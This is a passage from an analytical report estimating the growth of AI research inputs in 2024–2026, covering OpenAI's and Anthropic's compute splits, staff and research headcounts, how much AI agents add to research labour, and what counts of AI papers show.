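But the argument is about training the model that customers use, so a strict test should compare only the final training runs with serving. For OpenAI in 2024, final runs cost about $0.5 billion and serving cost $1.8 billion, a ratio of roughly 1 to 4. That is within a factor of ten, but serving is larger in this comparison. The argument doesn't cover experiments, which took most of the R&D money.

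Timing also affects the ratio of research to serving costs, because developers do research for products they will sell later. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 was 2.8 times what it spent on serving users that year, but only about 0.6 to 0.8 times what it spent on serving users in 2025. A fast-growing company can therefore seem to spend too much on research when it is preparing for more customers. Z.ai may be an extreme case, since it had only $27 million in revenue in the first half of 2025.

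Epoch AI notes that developers could reach a point where more training no longer reduces the compute needed to run their models. Further demand would then add to serving compute with nothing to offset it. Developers also can't predict demand exactly. The tradeoff between training and serving is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which research becomes a negligible part of compute, but the argument isn't precise enough to replace data on the actual split.

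### From OpenAI's fleet to its experiments

These ratios make it possible to estimate how many chips OpenAI used for experiments. Epoch AI's central estimate of the company's whole fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e. If 62 percent of that went to R&D, and 90 percent of R&D went to work other than final runs, then:

1.74 million × 0.62 × 0.90 ≈ 970,000 H100e

That is about 6 percent of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world total for all purposes.

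The calculation combines the 62 percent from OpenAI's 2025 accounts with the 90 percent from its 2024 budget. The share for work other than final training runs may have been higher than 90 percent in 2025, since R&D spending rose while GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Both ratios are shares of spending, so they equal shares of chips only if an H100e costs the same for every use. If OpenAI served users on older chips and did research on newer ones that cost more per H100e, research would have had fewer than 970,000 H100e. The ratios are also averages for a whole year, while the fleet estimate is for December 31. If serving grew faster than research during 2025, the R&D share in December was below the yearly average.

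The R&D share and the size of the fleet are the largest sources of error. An R&D share of 50 to 75 percent gives an estimate of about 780,000 to 1.17 million. Keeping the share at 62 percent and using Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for fleet size gives about 700,000 to 1.22 million.

### How fast experiment compute has grown

The series begins in 2024 because no usable split exists for 2022 or 2023. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had 384,000 H100e. With 74 percent of that going to R&D, and the same 90 percent of the R&D share going to work other than final runs, about 250,000 H100e went to experiments. Computing power for experiments grew about 3.8-fold during 2025, while the whole fleet grew 4.5-fold.

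An average over each year measures research effort better than a count on one day in December. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant exponential rate within each year, it averaged about 210,000 H100e in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. Experiments would have used about 140,000 of them in 2024 and 500,000 in 2025, a 3.5-fold increase. The range is 2.9-fold to 4.3-fold if the R&D share in 2025 was between 50 and 75 percent.

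OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. Part of the difference is that computing power got cheaper, and part may be that Epoch AI's fleet estimate for 2024 is too low.

The best evidence for 2026 is how Anthropic split its compute spending in the first half of the year. If half to two thirds of the $8.9 billion went to R&D, it was spending on R&D compute at a yearly rate of $9 billion to $12 billion, or 2.2 to 2.9 times its 2025 level. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would triple its R&D compute if research keeps the same share as in 2025.

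## How many people, and how many AI agents, do the research?

OpenAI grew from about 375 employees in January 2023 to about 3,000 in mid-2025, and Anthropic from 160 in mid-2023 to roughly 1,600 in 2025. These totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly. In 2026, AI agents also took over a good deal of research work. Measured by running time, OpenAI's agents are equivalent to almost six extra workers per researcher, but most other evidence suggests that they add less than one.

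### Staff numbers since 2022

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that the company had 375 employees. It had about 770 that November, when more than 700 of them signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there. In July 2023, The New York Times reported that Anthropic had 160 employees.

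Epoch AI's company database collects press reports of this kind. As of 2025, its data showed staff growing about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. At those rates, OpenAI would have about 7,400 employees in 2027 and Anthropic about 14,000. Working backward from those projections gives OpenAI about 2,600 employees in 2025 and 4,400 in 2026, and Anthropic about 1,600 in 2025 and 4,700 in 2026. The 2026 figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that the two companies are now similar in size.

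The growth rate for OpenAI looks low compared with French-Owen's account, in which staff tripled in one year. Press reports of headcount appear at irregular intervals, so the measured rate depends a lot on which reports the series includes.

Google DeepMind is harder to track because Alphabet reports only the staff of the whole group. That total fell from about 190,000 at the end of 2022 to 183,000 at the end of 2024, but the decline can't be used to infer DeepMind's size.

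Even an exact headcount for DeepMind would not be comparable with OpenAI's. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, note that Google's existing sales organization sells Gemini, so DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own. They also found 27 open jobs at xAI for people who produce or label training data, work that the other developers mostly give to outside firms. xAI's headcount therefore includes data workers whom its competitors' headcounts mostly leave out.

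### Why counts of the same company disagree

Market-research firms such as LeadIQ and RocketReach also publish staff numbers. Their counts for OpenAI were close to the press figures until the end of 2023 but have since been about twice as high. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

The firms don't publish their methods, so the cause is uncertain. If they rely on professional profiles, they could be counting contractors, people who have left without updating their profiles, and people who build products with OpenAI's software and list the company as an employer. All of these groups would have grown after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

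Estimates of staff growth depend heavily on the source. If OpenAI went from 770 employees in late 2023 to 2,600 in 2025, its staff grew 3.4-fold. A market-research series that starts at the same level and ends twice as high shows 6.8-fold growth. At Anthropic, press figures show the faster growth instead, because they started below the market-research figures and have been catching up. Using press reports for one company and market research for the other could therefore badly distort a comparison of their growth.

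Press figures are better for OpenAI because they fit public statements from people who worked there. The choice of series should matter less for Anthropic as the two converge.

### How many employees do research?

Job postings give some idea of how the mix of staff is changing. In early March 2026, research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's open roles and 7 percent of OpenAI's, according to Denain and Hutcheson. Sales and related roles made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 openings in all, about 50 of them in research.

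These are shares of hiring, and the research share of existing staff could be much higher. A posting also may not mean one hire, since a company may use a single "Research Engineer" listing to hire ten people or nobody. But if research is a small part of hiring, growth in total headcount will exaggerate the growth in researchers. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, including 1,200 who do research, and hires 2,000 more, including 200 who do research. Its total staff grows by 50 percent and its research staff by 17 percent.

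The number also depends on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its staff use AI agents, counts everyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. This definition is reasonable for measuring effort, because experiments on thousands of chips need engineers to keep them running. But it is much broader than the research category in a list of job postings, so dividing a count based on one by a count based on the other would give a meaningless share.

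MiniMax, a smaller developer, had 385 employees at the end of September 2025, according to its Hong Kong prospectus. About 74 percent of them, or around 285 people, worked in R&D. The company spent $142 million on R&D compute in nine months, or about $500,000 per R&D employee.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings. Over several years, such an archive could show whether research hiring speeds up or slows down, though it would not count people who leave.

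### Counting the whole field

Counts of company staff leave out universities, smaller firms and most of China. To measure the whole field, people usually count either distinct authors of AI papers or professional profiles that mention AI skills.

In 2019 Element AI, a Canadian company, estimated the supply of AI talent in the two usual ways. It found about 22,400 people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2018, and about 36,500 who described themselves on LinkedIn as AI specialists, about 60 percent more.

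Neither author counts nor profile counts measure hours of work. An author count gives a student with one co-authored paper the same weight as a full-time scientist, and it misses researchers whose employers don't let them publish. A profile count includes those researchers if they have profiles, but it also includes people who apply existing models to insurance claims. It can also rise without anyone changing jobs, because data analysts had good reason to add "AI" to their job titles after 2022. Growth in profiles since then probably exceeds growth in research.

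### What the bidding for researchers shows

Employers value some researchers far more than others, which a headcount doesn't show. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta, a competitor, had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. The New York Times later reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, with a package worth about $250 million over four years.

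That is about $62 million a year. The amount seems less strange compared with the spending such a person may direct. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of R&D expenses to Microsoft in 2025, mostly for computing power. A researcher who improved the use of a budget that size by 0.6 percent would be worth about that much. As compute budgets grow, the same small difference in judgment is worth more money, so pay at the top can rise even if talented researchers are no scarcer than before.

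Companies may also be paying partly for things other than research ability. A researcher from a leading laboratory knows which expensive ideas failed there, and hiring that person weakens a competitor. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, the number of researchers in the field stays the same.

Still, the offers are good evidence that companies could not quickly train or hire substitutes for a small group of people. If ordinary researchers could have done the same work, Meta could have hired about 60 of them at $1 million each for $62 million a year.

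Economists often adjust for differences in skill by weighting each worker by pay. This works badly when laboratories are bidding up pay. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers paid $1 million each and ten stars paid $60 million each. The stars make up 1 percent of the staff and 37.5 percent of the payroll. If the stars earned $1 million each the year before, the payroll has risen by 58 percent even though nobody has joined. To avoid counting this as more effort, an analyst would have to keep each person's weight fixed from year to year, which requires data on individuals that no laboratory publishes.

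### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's September report describes how its researchers use coding agents, mainly its own Codex. These agents can write and run software with little supervision. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August, the research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

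OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which ranges from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, the agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, and fewer researchers were attending the office hours that some teams had held to help with broken experiments. High-level planning was still a very small part of the output.

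OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier*, in November 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays its main figures. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

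In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference.

Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, the agents have started to help find ideas as well as test them.

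### Counting agents by running time

By October, running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the earlier figure of 3.1 to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday, including the time of subagents that other agents had started. Running time is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread. A researcher who gives the same problem to five agents and keeps one answer uses five times as much agent time as one who runs a single agent, and may get the same result. Comparing agent-hours with human hours also assumes that an agent accomplishes as much in an hour as a person.

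The amount of text that agents produce has similar problems as a measure. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Employees in legal roles generated 13 times as many, but OpenAI was surely not doing 13 times as much legal work.

### Counting agents by spending

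The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the list prices that outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to:

$2,400 × 250 = $600,000 a year

This is a yearly rate based on one month, and actual spending in 2026 will be much lower. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, or about $150,000 a year. The fourfold rise in two months fits Epoch AI's early October finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

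The median also doesn't show how uneven the use is. In August the top tenth of the research organization each used more than $7,000 a day. Since half the staff used at least $600, the average must have been at least $940, even if the other half used nothing. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would therefore give too low a total. In the later data, Udinmwen reports use of up to $23,000 a day.

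List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, because they include a profit margin. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of serving customers was at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was 57 cents per dollar, though that covers more than computing power. At these ratios, $600,000 of use at list prices would cost OpenAI about $108,000 to $342,000.

If OpenAI is short of chips, list prices could still be the right measure of cost, because an hour of agent time for a researcher is an hour OpenAI can't sell. Either way, $600,000 probably overstates the value of the marginal uses. OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its employees use, and researchers who pay nothing will start tasks that are worth less to them than the list price.

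Spending alone doesn't show how much research the agents accomplish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has considered comparing human and agent research by the money spent on each. In principle, this could give an exchange rate. If $500 of agent time produced a result that would otherwise take $1,000 of a researcher's time, then $2,400 of agent time would be worth $4,800 of researcher time. But the necessary data are scarce. METR notes that most benchmarks of AI research have no human results to compare with, or only a score after 8 or 40 hours of work, and that the benchmark problems are often much simpler than those at a leading laboratory.

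### Counting agents by completed tasks

Completed tasks are closer to what one would want from an extra researcher. But a success rate isn't an amount of work, and it has to be combined with the number of tasks and the human time that each would have taken:

labor saved = tasks × human hours per task × success rate − time spent delegating and checking

Suppose a researcher gives agents four tasks a day that would each take a person three hours, and 46 percent succeed. That is 5.5 hours of useful work. If writing the instructions and checking the results takes the researcher 20 minutes per task, the net saving is 4.2 hours, or about half a workday. The agents' running time could be many times longer than the time saved.

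The success rates are hard to interpret. Researchers choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed during 2026, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent could come from better agents, better choices of task, or both. Some successes also depended on human help. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

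Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of all the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they would take people, which makes the result easier to convert into labor. If people did the other 74 percent and spent no time on the work that Claude led, the total work done was 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times what people did themselves.

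This estimate could be too high, because people spend time supervising and some of the extra tasks may not have been worth a person's time. It could also be too low, because it leaves out Claude's help with work that people led. Claude also generated some of the ratings behind the index, which is a reason for some caution.

### Counting agents by speedup

Another approach is to estimate how much agents speed up research, most simply by asking researchers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI tools, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains are so large.

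OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, each person with agents does the work of 1.67 people without them.

An estimate based on code output is higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. In one standard economic model, the gain is 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the job, so a share of one third gives a twofold gain and a share of one half gives a 2.8-fold gain. These figures assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but agents can easily write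 long code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

The most thorough evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

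METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as the historical rate, and AI multiplied that speed by about 1.6. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR's estimate is uncertain because the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Other estimates also vary. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt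 had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

A bigger problem for measuring effort is that the pace of progress is an output. If an economist used it to estimate how many researchers the agents were worth, then divided progress by effort to get research productivity, the result would be partly circular. Converting a speedup into researchers also requires knowing how progress responds to extra people. A 1.6-fold speedup is equivalent to having 1.6 times as many researchers if progress is proportional to labor, but 2.6 times as many if progress rises with the square root of labor.

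### Do agents belong in the count?

The table converts each kind of evidence into extra researchers per human researcher. The spending rows use an assumed cost of $1 million per researcher per year.

| Way of counting | Evidence | Extra researchers per human researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher at OpenAI, October | 5.7 |
| Spending at list prices | $600,000 a year at OpenAI | 0.6 |
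| Spending at estimated cost | $108,000 to $342,000 a year | 0.1–0.3 |
| Work led by AI | 26 percent of R&D at Anthropic, August | 0.35 |
| Staff people would trade | 40 percent of headcount at OpenAI | 0.67 |
| Measured speedup | 1.6-fold from AI at Anthropic, if progress is proportional to labor | 0.6 |

The running-time row is the clear outlier. The other rows suggest that by late 2026 agents added between 0.1 and 0.7 of a researcher for each human researcher. Those rows come from different companies and months and rest on some strong assumptions, so their agreement may be partly luck. The true figure could be above one if Kwa is right or if progress rises less than proportionally with labor.

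AI agents do work that researchers used to do, but in the accounts they are computing power. A company that adds agents to its headcount and also includes their chips in its R&D compute counts the same resource twice. It is better to include only people in the headcount, count the agents' chips as R&D compute, and report the agents' use separately.

Subtracting inference from a company's compute was a reasonable way to isolate research when nearly all inference was for customers, but it now removes too much because research agents also use inference. If the 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute that went to AI-driven research in one week of July was all inference, and R&D was two thirds of the company's compute, then research agents used about 8 percent of the total. An analyst who removed all inference would put research at 59 percent of the company's compute instead of 67. The error would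 be larger if the analyst also removed the inference that developers use to make synthetic data or to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

The share for agents may rise quickly, but spending on them can't double every month for long. If OpenAI had 1,500 researchers who each used $600,000 of AI a year, the total would be $900 million, or about 2 percent of the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2026. If that spending doubled every month, it would reach the full $50 billion within six months.

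### How fast research labor has grown

OpenAI's total staff grew about eightfold from January 2023 to mid-2025. It grew about fourfold from November 2023 to mid-2025, while the company's computing power grew 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Anthropic's staff grew about tenfold from mid-2023 to 2025. No comparable series exists for research staff alone, but the job postings suggest that research staff grew more slowly, at least recently.

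For 2026, Epoch AI's earlier trends imply that staff numbers grew a further 1.7-fold at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. If research staff grew at the same rates, and agents went from adding almost nothing to adding the equivalent of 0.1 to 0.7 researchers per human researcher, research labor grew 1.9- to 2.9-fold at OpenAI and 3.3- to 5.1-fold at Anthropic.

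## What do counts of research papers show?

The number of new computer science papers on arXiv, a free repository of research papers, nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Stanford University's count of AI papers grew by only about a quarter from 2022 to 2024, while submissions to one leading conference more than tripled from 2022 to 2025. These growth rates differ partly because each count uses different criteria for what to include.

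Even a perfect count would be an indirect measure, because papers are something research produces:

published papers = research effort × papers written per unit of effort × share published

The number of papers written per unit of effort and the share that researchers publish have both changed since 2022. Suppose a field triples its effort, writing tools raise the number of papers per unit of effort by a third, and the share published falls by half. The number of published papers then only doubles.

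### Three ways to decide what an AI paper is

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes a yearly statistical report on AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, the latest year it covers, up 6.3 percent from 2023. The previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counts about 243,000 in 2023, up 19.7 percent from 2022, which implies about 203,000 in 2022.

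Both editions start from English-language papers that OpenAlex, an open database of publications, labels as computer science. A program then compares each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 research topics. It looks for exact topic names, then for words with related meanings, and finally drops topics that don't fit the rest of the paper. This method classified about 41 percent of computer science papers in 2024 as AI papers. A sociology paper that uses machine learning counts only if OpenAlex also labels it as computer science.

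On arXiv, authors choose a main category for their paper and can cross-list it in others. *Article statistics for 2022* gives 70,084 new computer science papers that year, and *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823, or 1.95 times as many. If papers cross-listed from other fields such as statistics are included, the 2025 count is 1.86 times the 2022 count.

These totals cover all of computer science, and narrowing them to AI is hard because arXiv divides AI research among several categories. According to *Computer Science*, arXiv's list of categories, Artificial Intelligence (cs.AI) covers all areas of AI except those with their own category, such as machine learning and computer vision. A paper on training language models may therefore appear in cs.AI only because its authors cross-listed it there.

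The AI vendor MoClaw finds that arXiv's cs.AI category grew 13.2-fold from 2018 to 2025, while a group of AI categories including cs.AI grew 6.5-fold. At constant growth rates, cs.AI would triple in three years and the group would grow 2.2-fold. These figures are rough because MoClaw counts a cross-listed paper once in each category and lists three categories in the group in one place and four in another.

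The third kind of source is the main machine learning conferences: NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors decide what belongs by choosing where to submit, though reviewers can disagree. The boundary is loose, since NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) welcomes interdisciplinary work that doesn't fit existing categories.

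The NeurIPS 2025 main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 papers, according to official figures that the forum user root relays in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*. The other conference figures below are rounded from the organizers' counts.

| Year | Stanford HAI, AI publications | NeurIPS submissions | ICML submissions | ICLR submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 203,000 | 10,400 | 5,600 | 3,400 |
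| 2023 | 243,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 5,000 |
| 2024 | 258,000 | 15,700 | 9,500 | 7,200 |
| 2025 | not yet available | 21,600 | 12,100 | 11,600 |

Average growth was about 13 percent a year in Stanford HAI's count, 25 percent in arXiv's computer science papers, 27 percent at NeurIPS, 29 percent at ICML and 51 percent at ICLR. ICLR started from the smallest base, and some of its growth probably came from authors who would once have submitted elsewhere.

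Submission totals also include many papers more than once, because authors usually send a rejected paper to the next conference. If each conference accepts a quarter of submissions and authors resubmit until they succeed, a paper needs four submissions on average. Resubmission inflates the total a lot but its growth only a little, since NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in both 2022 and 2025.

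Stanford HAI's figure of 6.3 percent growth in papers for 2024 may be too low. The share of papers with no known country jumped from 21 to 39 percent that year, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's coverage. If the database now lacks more authors' institutions, it may also lack some papers.

### Companies publish less of what they learn

In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI classed as notable, and universities produced one. But according to Stanford HAI, companies wrote only 11.5 percent of AI papers in 2024. A count of papers therefore mostly measures the work of organizations that build few of these models.

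Companies' share of papers appears to have risen from 7.1 percent in 2023, but I doubt that they suddenly published much more. The university share fell from 85 to 68 percent in the same year, which is far too large a change for such a big field. The calculation leaves out papers whose authors' institutions are unknown, so if the database lost mainly university affiliations in 2024, the company share would have risen even if nobody had changed what they published.

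The most-cited papers are better evidence that companies have become more secretive. Companies alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, 7 of those of 2023 and 6 of those of 2024. Companies and universities together produced 35 in 2022 and 25 in 2023. Some of the fall could be due to companies writing more papers with other partners, such as government laboratories, but that category grew by only seven papers from 2022 to 2023.

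Stanford HAI says that many industrial laboratories publish less often or disclose fewer details as competition increases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The embargo delays papers rather than suppressing them, but six months is a long time when competitors could use the results immediately.

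Some publications also contain much less than they used to. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report was among the most-cited AI publications of 2023, although it left out the model's size and how it was trained. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

Paper counts could miss a great deal of research if laboratories publish a smaller share of their findings. For example, a laboratory that publishes 60 of its 100 findings one year and 60 of its 300 findings the next has the same paper count in both years, even though it made three times as many findings in the second.

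### Writing tools raise output per author

Language models that help researchers write cause the opposite error. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect using 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review. The preprints were posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology repository bioRxiv and the social science repository SSRN.

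To detect help from a language model, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the wording of the rewrites with that of the originals. They then looked for the model's vocabulary in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper flagged this way, and compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted.

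| Repository | Increase in papers after adoption |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% |
| SSRN | 59.8% |

The increase was larger for people who probably write in a second language. It ranged from 43 to 89 percent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24 to 46 percent for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This fits the explanation that the tools mainly save writing time.

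But the study doesn't prove that the tools caused the increase. Researchers chose whether to adopt them, and those who did may already have been about to publish more. The detector also has more chances to flag someone who submits many papers, so the recorded adoption date could fall more often in a productive period. On the other hand, the detector misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, so some of the supposed non-adopters may have been using the tools, which could make the measured increase too small.

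It's also uncertain how well the results apply to AI research. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the comparison. Their data also end before the much better models of 2025 and 2026.

The arXiv result can still give a rough estimate of how much of the growth in papers the tools could explain. If every computer science author adopted them between 2022 and 2025 and wrote 36 percent more papers as a result, removing that effect would reduce the growth from 1.95-fold to about 1.43-fold. With an effect of 89 percent, the highest in the study, almost no growth would remain.

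As the number of papers grows, their quality may also fall. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to pass peer review if they were written without AI writing tools, but less likely if they were written with them. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so the pattern extends to machine learning.

Repositories and conferences have begun to restrict such papers, which affects the counts again. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer science review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, must pass peer review before authors can post them. According to 404 Media, arXiv complained of reviews that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Authors must supply proof of acceptance, according to The Decoder.

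The new rule had little visible effect on the total. New computer science papers fell from 13,732 in October to 11,386 in November and 10,905 in December, but they also fell late in 2022. From January to October, arXiv received 1.97 times as many papers as in the same months of 2022. In November and December, it received 1.88 times as many. If the ratio had stayed at 1.97, the last two months would have had about 1,000 more papers, or 4 percent, though something other than the rule could have caused that difference.

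NeurIPS (2026) requires authors in its position paper track to write the text substantially themselves. The organizers decided to ask for evidence of human involvement in 123 submissions, 12.7 percent of the total.

### Papers that use AI without improving it

None of the three kinds of source separates research that uses AI from research that tries to improve it. For example, a hospital team that trains an existing model to read X-rays is doing research with AI, but usually isn't looking for a better way to build it.

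For example, arXiv's *Authors and titles for January 2026* lists a paper on reducing the cost of a production line under machine learning and under neural and evolutionary computing. Almost any tally by category would count it as an AI paper, along with a paper on a new training method for language models.

The number of papers applying AI to other fields is growing quickly. AI-related papers in the natural sciences rose 26 percent in 2025, to between 5.8 and 8.8 percent of all papers in those fields, according to AI Index figures reported by United Nations University. In software engineering, the blogger behind Shape of Code calculated that at the current rate every new arXiv paper would concern language models within about 18 months, but expects growth to slow before then.

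The line between applying AI and improving it isn't always clear. Someone who applies a model to protein data may invent a technique that works elsewhere, and a software engineering paper on coding agents may help developers train better agents. People could read a random sample of papers from each year and estimate the share that tries to improve AI. Without adjusting for that share, growth in AI papers probably overstates growth in published research on improving AI.

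### What paper counts are good for

Despite these problems, paper counts are useful because anyone can check them without leaked accounts or satellite images, and some go back decades. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* lists 90 papers at the first NeurIPS in 1987. The conference accepted 59 times as many in 2025, an average growth of 11 percent a year, so the growth since 2022 is fast even for a field that was already expanding.

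Counts of papers also include researchers who don't appear in company data. At least two thirds of AI papers in 2024 came from universities, where most researchers have budgets too small to make much difference to a total of the industry's spending. If the next useful idea needs little compute, these researchers have a reasonable chance of finding it.

Paper counts are perhaps most useful for showing which topics researchers are studying. Stanford HAI's count of papers on generative AI rose from about 13,000 in 2023 to 34,000 in 2024, while papers on evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by varying and selecting them, stayed at about 17,000. No figure for spending or chips gives this kind of detail. Some of the rise may come from authors adding a fashionable term to their abstracts, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 2.6-fold increase in one year.

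More papers don't necessarily mean that research covers more topics, either. A study described in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* found that AI tools help individual scientists do more but narrow the range of topics that scientists collectively focus on.

### Weighting by citations and counting authors

One possible fix is to weight each paper by how often others cite it, which reduces the influence of papers that nobody uses, including most of the low-effort ones. Weighting may also help distinguish papers that apply models from papers that develop them, because the hospital team cites the paper that introduced its model, but few researchers building models will cite the hospital team's paper.

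Comparisons between countries can change a great deal when papers are weighted by citations. In 2024 China accounted for 18 percent of AI papers and the United States for 7 percent, but the United States contributed to 46 of the 100 most cited papers and China to 41.

However, citations measure influence, which is closer to the results of research than to the effort behind it. A careful experiment that fails can take as much work as one that succeeds but will attract far fewer citations. New papers have also had less time to collect citations, so a fair comparison would count them at the same age, say two years after publication. Even then, total citations rise when more people write papers, because each paper cites others. A list of the 100 most-cited papers avoids that problem but can't measure growth, because it always has 100 papers.

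Citations don't solve the problem of secrecy. An unpublished result gets none, while the GPT-4 report gets thousands because people use the model.

Counting distinct authors corrects better for the effect of writing tools. If 1,000 people write two papers each and new tools let them write three, the paper count rises by half but the author count doesn't change. Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2025 Papers & Highlights* (2025) lists about 21,000 authors for about 5,300 papers.

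Author counts can also overstate growth in research effort when author lists get longer. If teams start listing as authors the engineers or students they used to thank only in the acknowledgments, the count rises with no extra work.

Neither correction includes unpublished research, so papers remain a poor measure of effort at the leading developers. For published research, the most useful series would be the number of distinct authors who write about improving AI, if someone classified the papers the same way each year.

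### How fast publication has grown

Stanford HAI's count of AI papers grew by a factor of about 1.3 from 2022 to 2024. From 2022 to 2025, the number of new computer science papers on arXiv grew by a factor of 1.95, and submissions grew by a factor of about 2.1 at NeurIPS, 2.2 at ICML and 3.4 at ICLR.

Figures for 2026 are incomplete. ICLR received more than 19,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, over five times as many as for 2022, but authors submitted them by September 2025. arXiv's computer science list for January 2026 had at least 10,471 entries, including cross-lists, which was 9 percent more than a year earlier.

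## Which inputs best explain progress in AI?

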